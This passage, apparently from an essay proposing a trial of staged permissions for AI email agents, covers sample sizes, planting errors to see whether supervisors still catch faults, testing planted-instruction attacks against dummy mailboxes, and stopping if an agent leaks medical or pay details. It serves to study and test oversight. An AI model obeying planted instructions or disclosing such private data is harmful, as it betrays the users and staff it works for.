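where *a* and *b* are the two error rates and *m* is the number of replies checked per team. The letter *k* measures how much teams differ from one another, as the standard deviation of their error rates divided by the average. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 1,200 replies checked per team and *k* at 0.5, the formula gives 14.7, or 15 teams. That makes 150 people in each arm and 450 in total. At a minute per reply, the assessors would need 900 hours.

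Serious errors are harder to study. If they fall from one in 1,000 replies to one in 2,000, the same checking would require 50 teams in each arm, or 1,500 people in total. The researchers would need only 19 teams per arm if they checked all 6,000 qualifying replies from each team, but that would take 1,900 hours per arm. They could save time by having a model screen all the replies and following up every complaint, but some serious errors would escape both.

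The software would record how much time people in each arm spend on prompts, digests, reviews and corrections. The researchers could test whether supervisors still notice faults by planting ten errors in each user's daily digests over the last 60 days, using messages that never leave the system. With 1,500 planted errors in each arm, they should be able to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share people catch.

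The trial should include at least one model update, made on the same day in every arm, because updates are the biggest difference between staged trust in software and a staged driving licence. Researchers could test attacks separately by sending planted instructions to dummy mailboxes that use each arm's settings. They would also need a rule for stopping early, for example if any agent discloses someone's medical or pay details.

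A fourth arm could give agents the extra permission after 20 days regardless of their record. Comparing it with the staged arm would show whether basing promotion on an agent's record matters, or only the delay. The difference between these two arms is probably smaller than the one between staged and immediate permission, so detecting it would take many more teams. A large maker could recruit them from its customers, but an outside group should assign the teams to arms and judge the errors, because the maker would profit from a result that favours fewer approvals.
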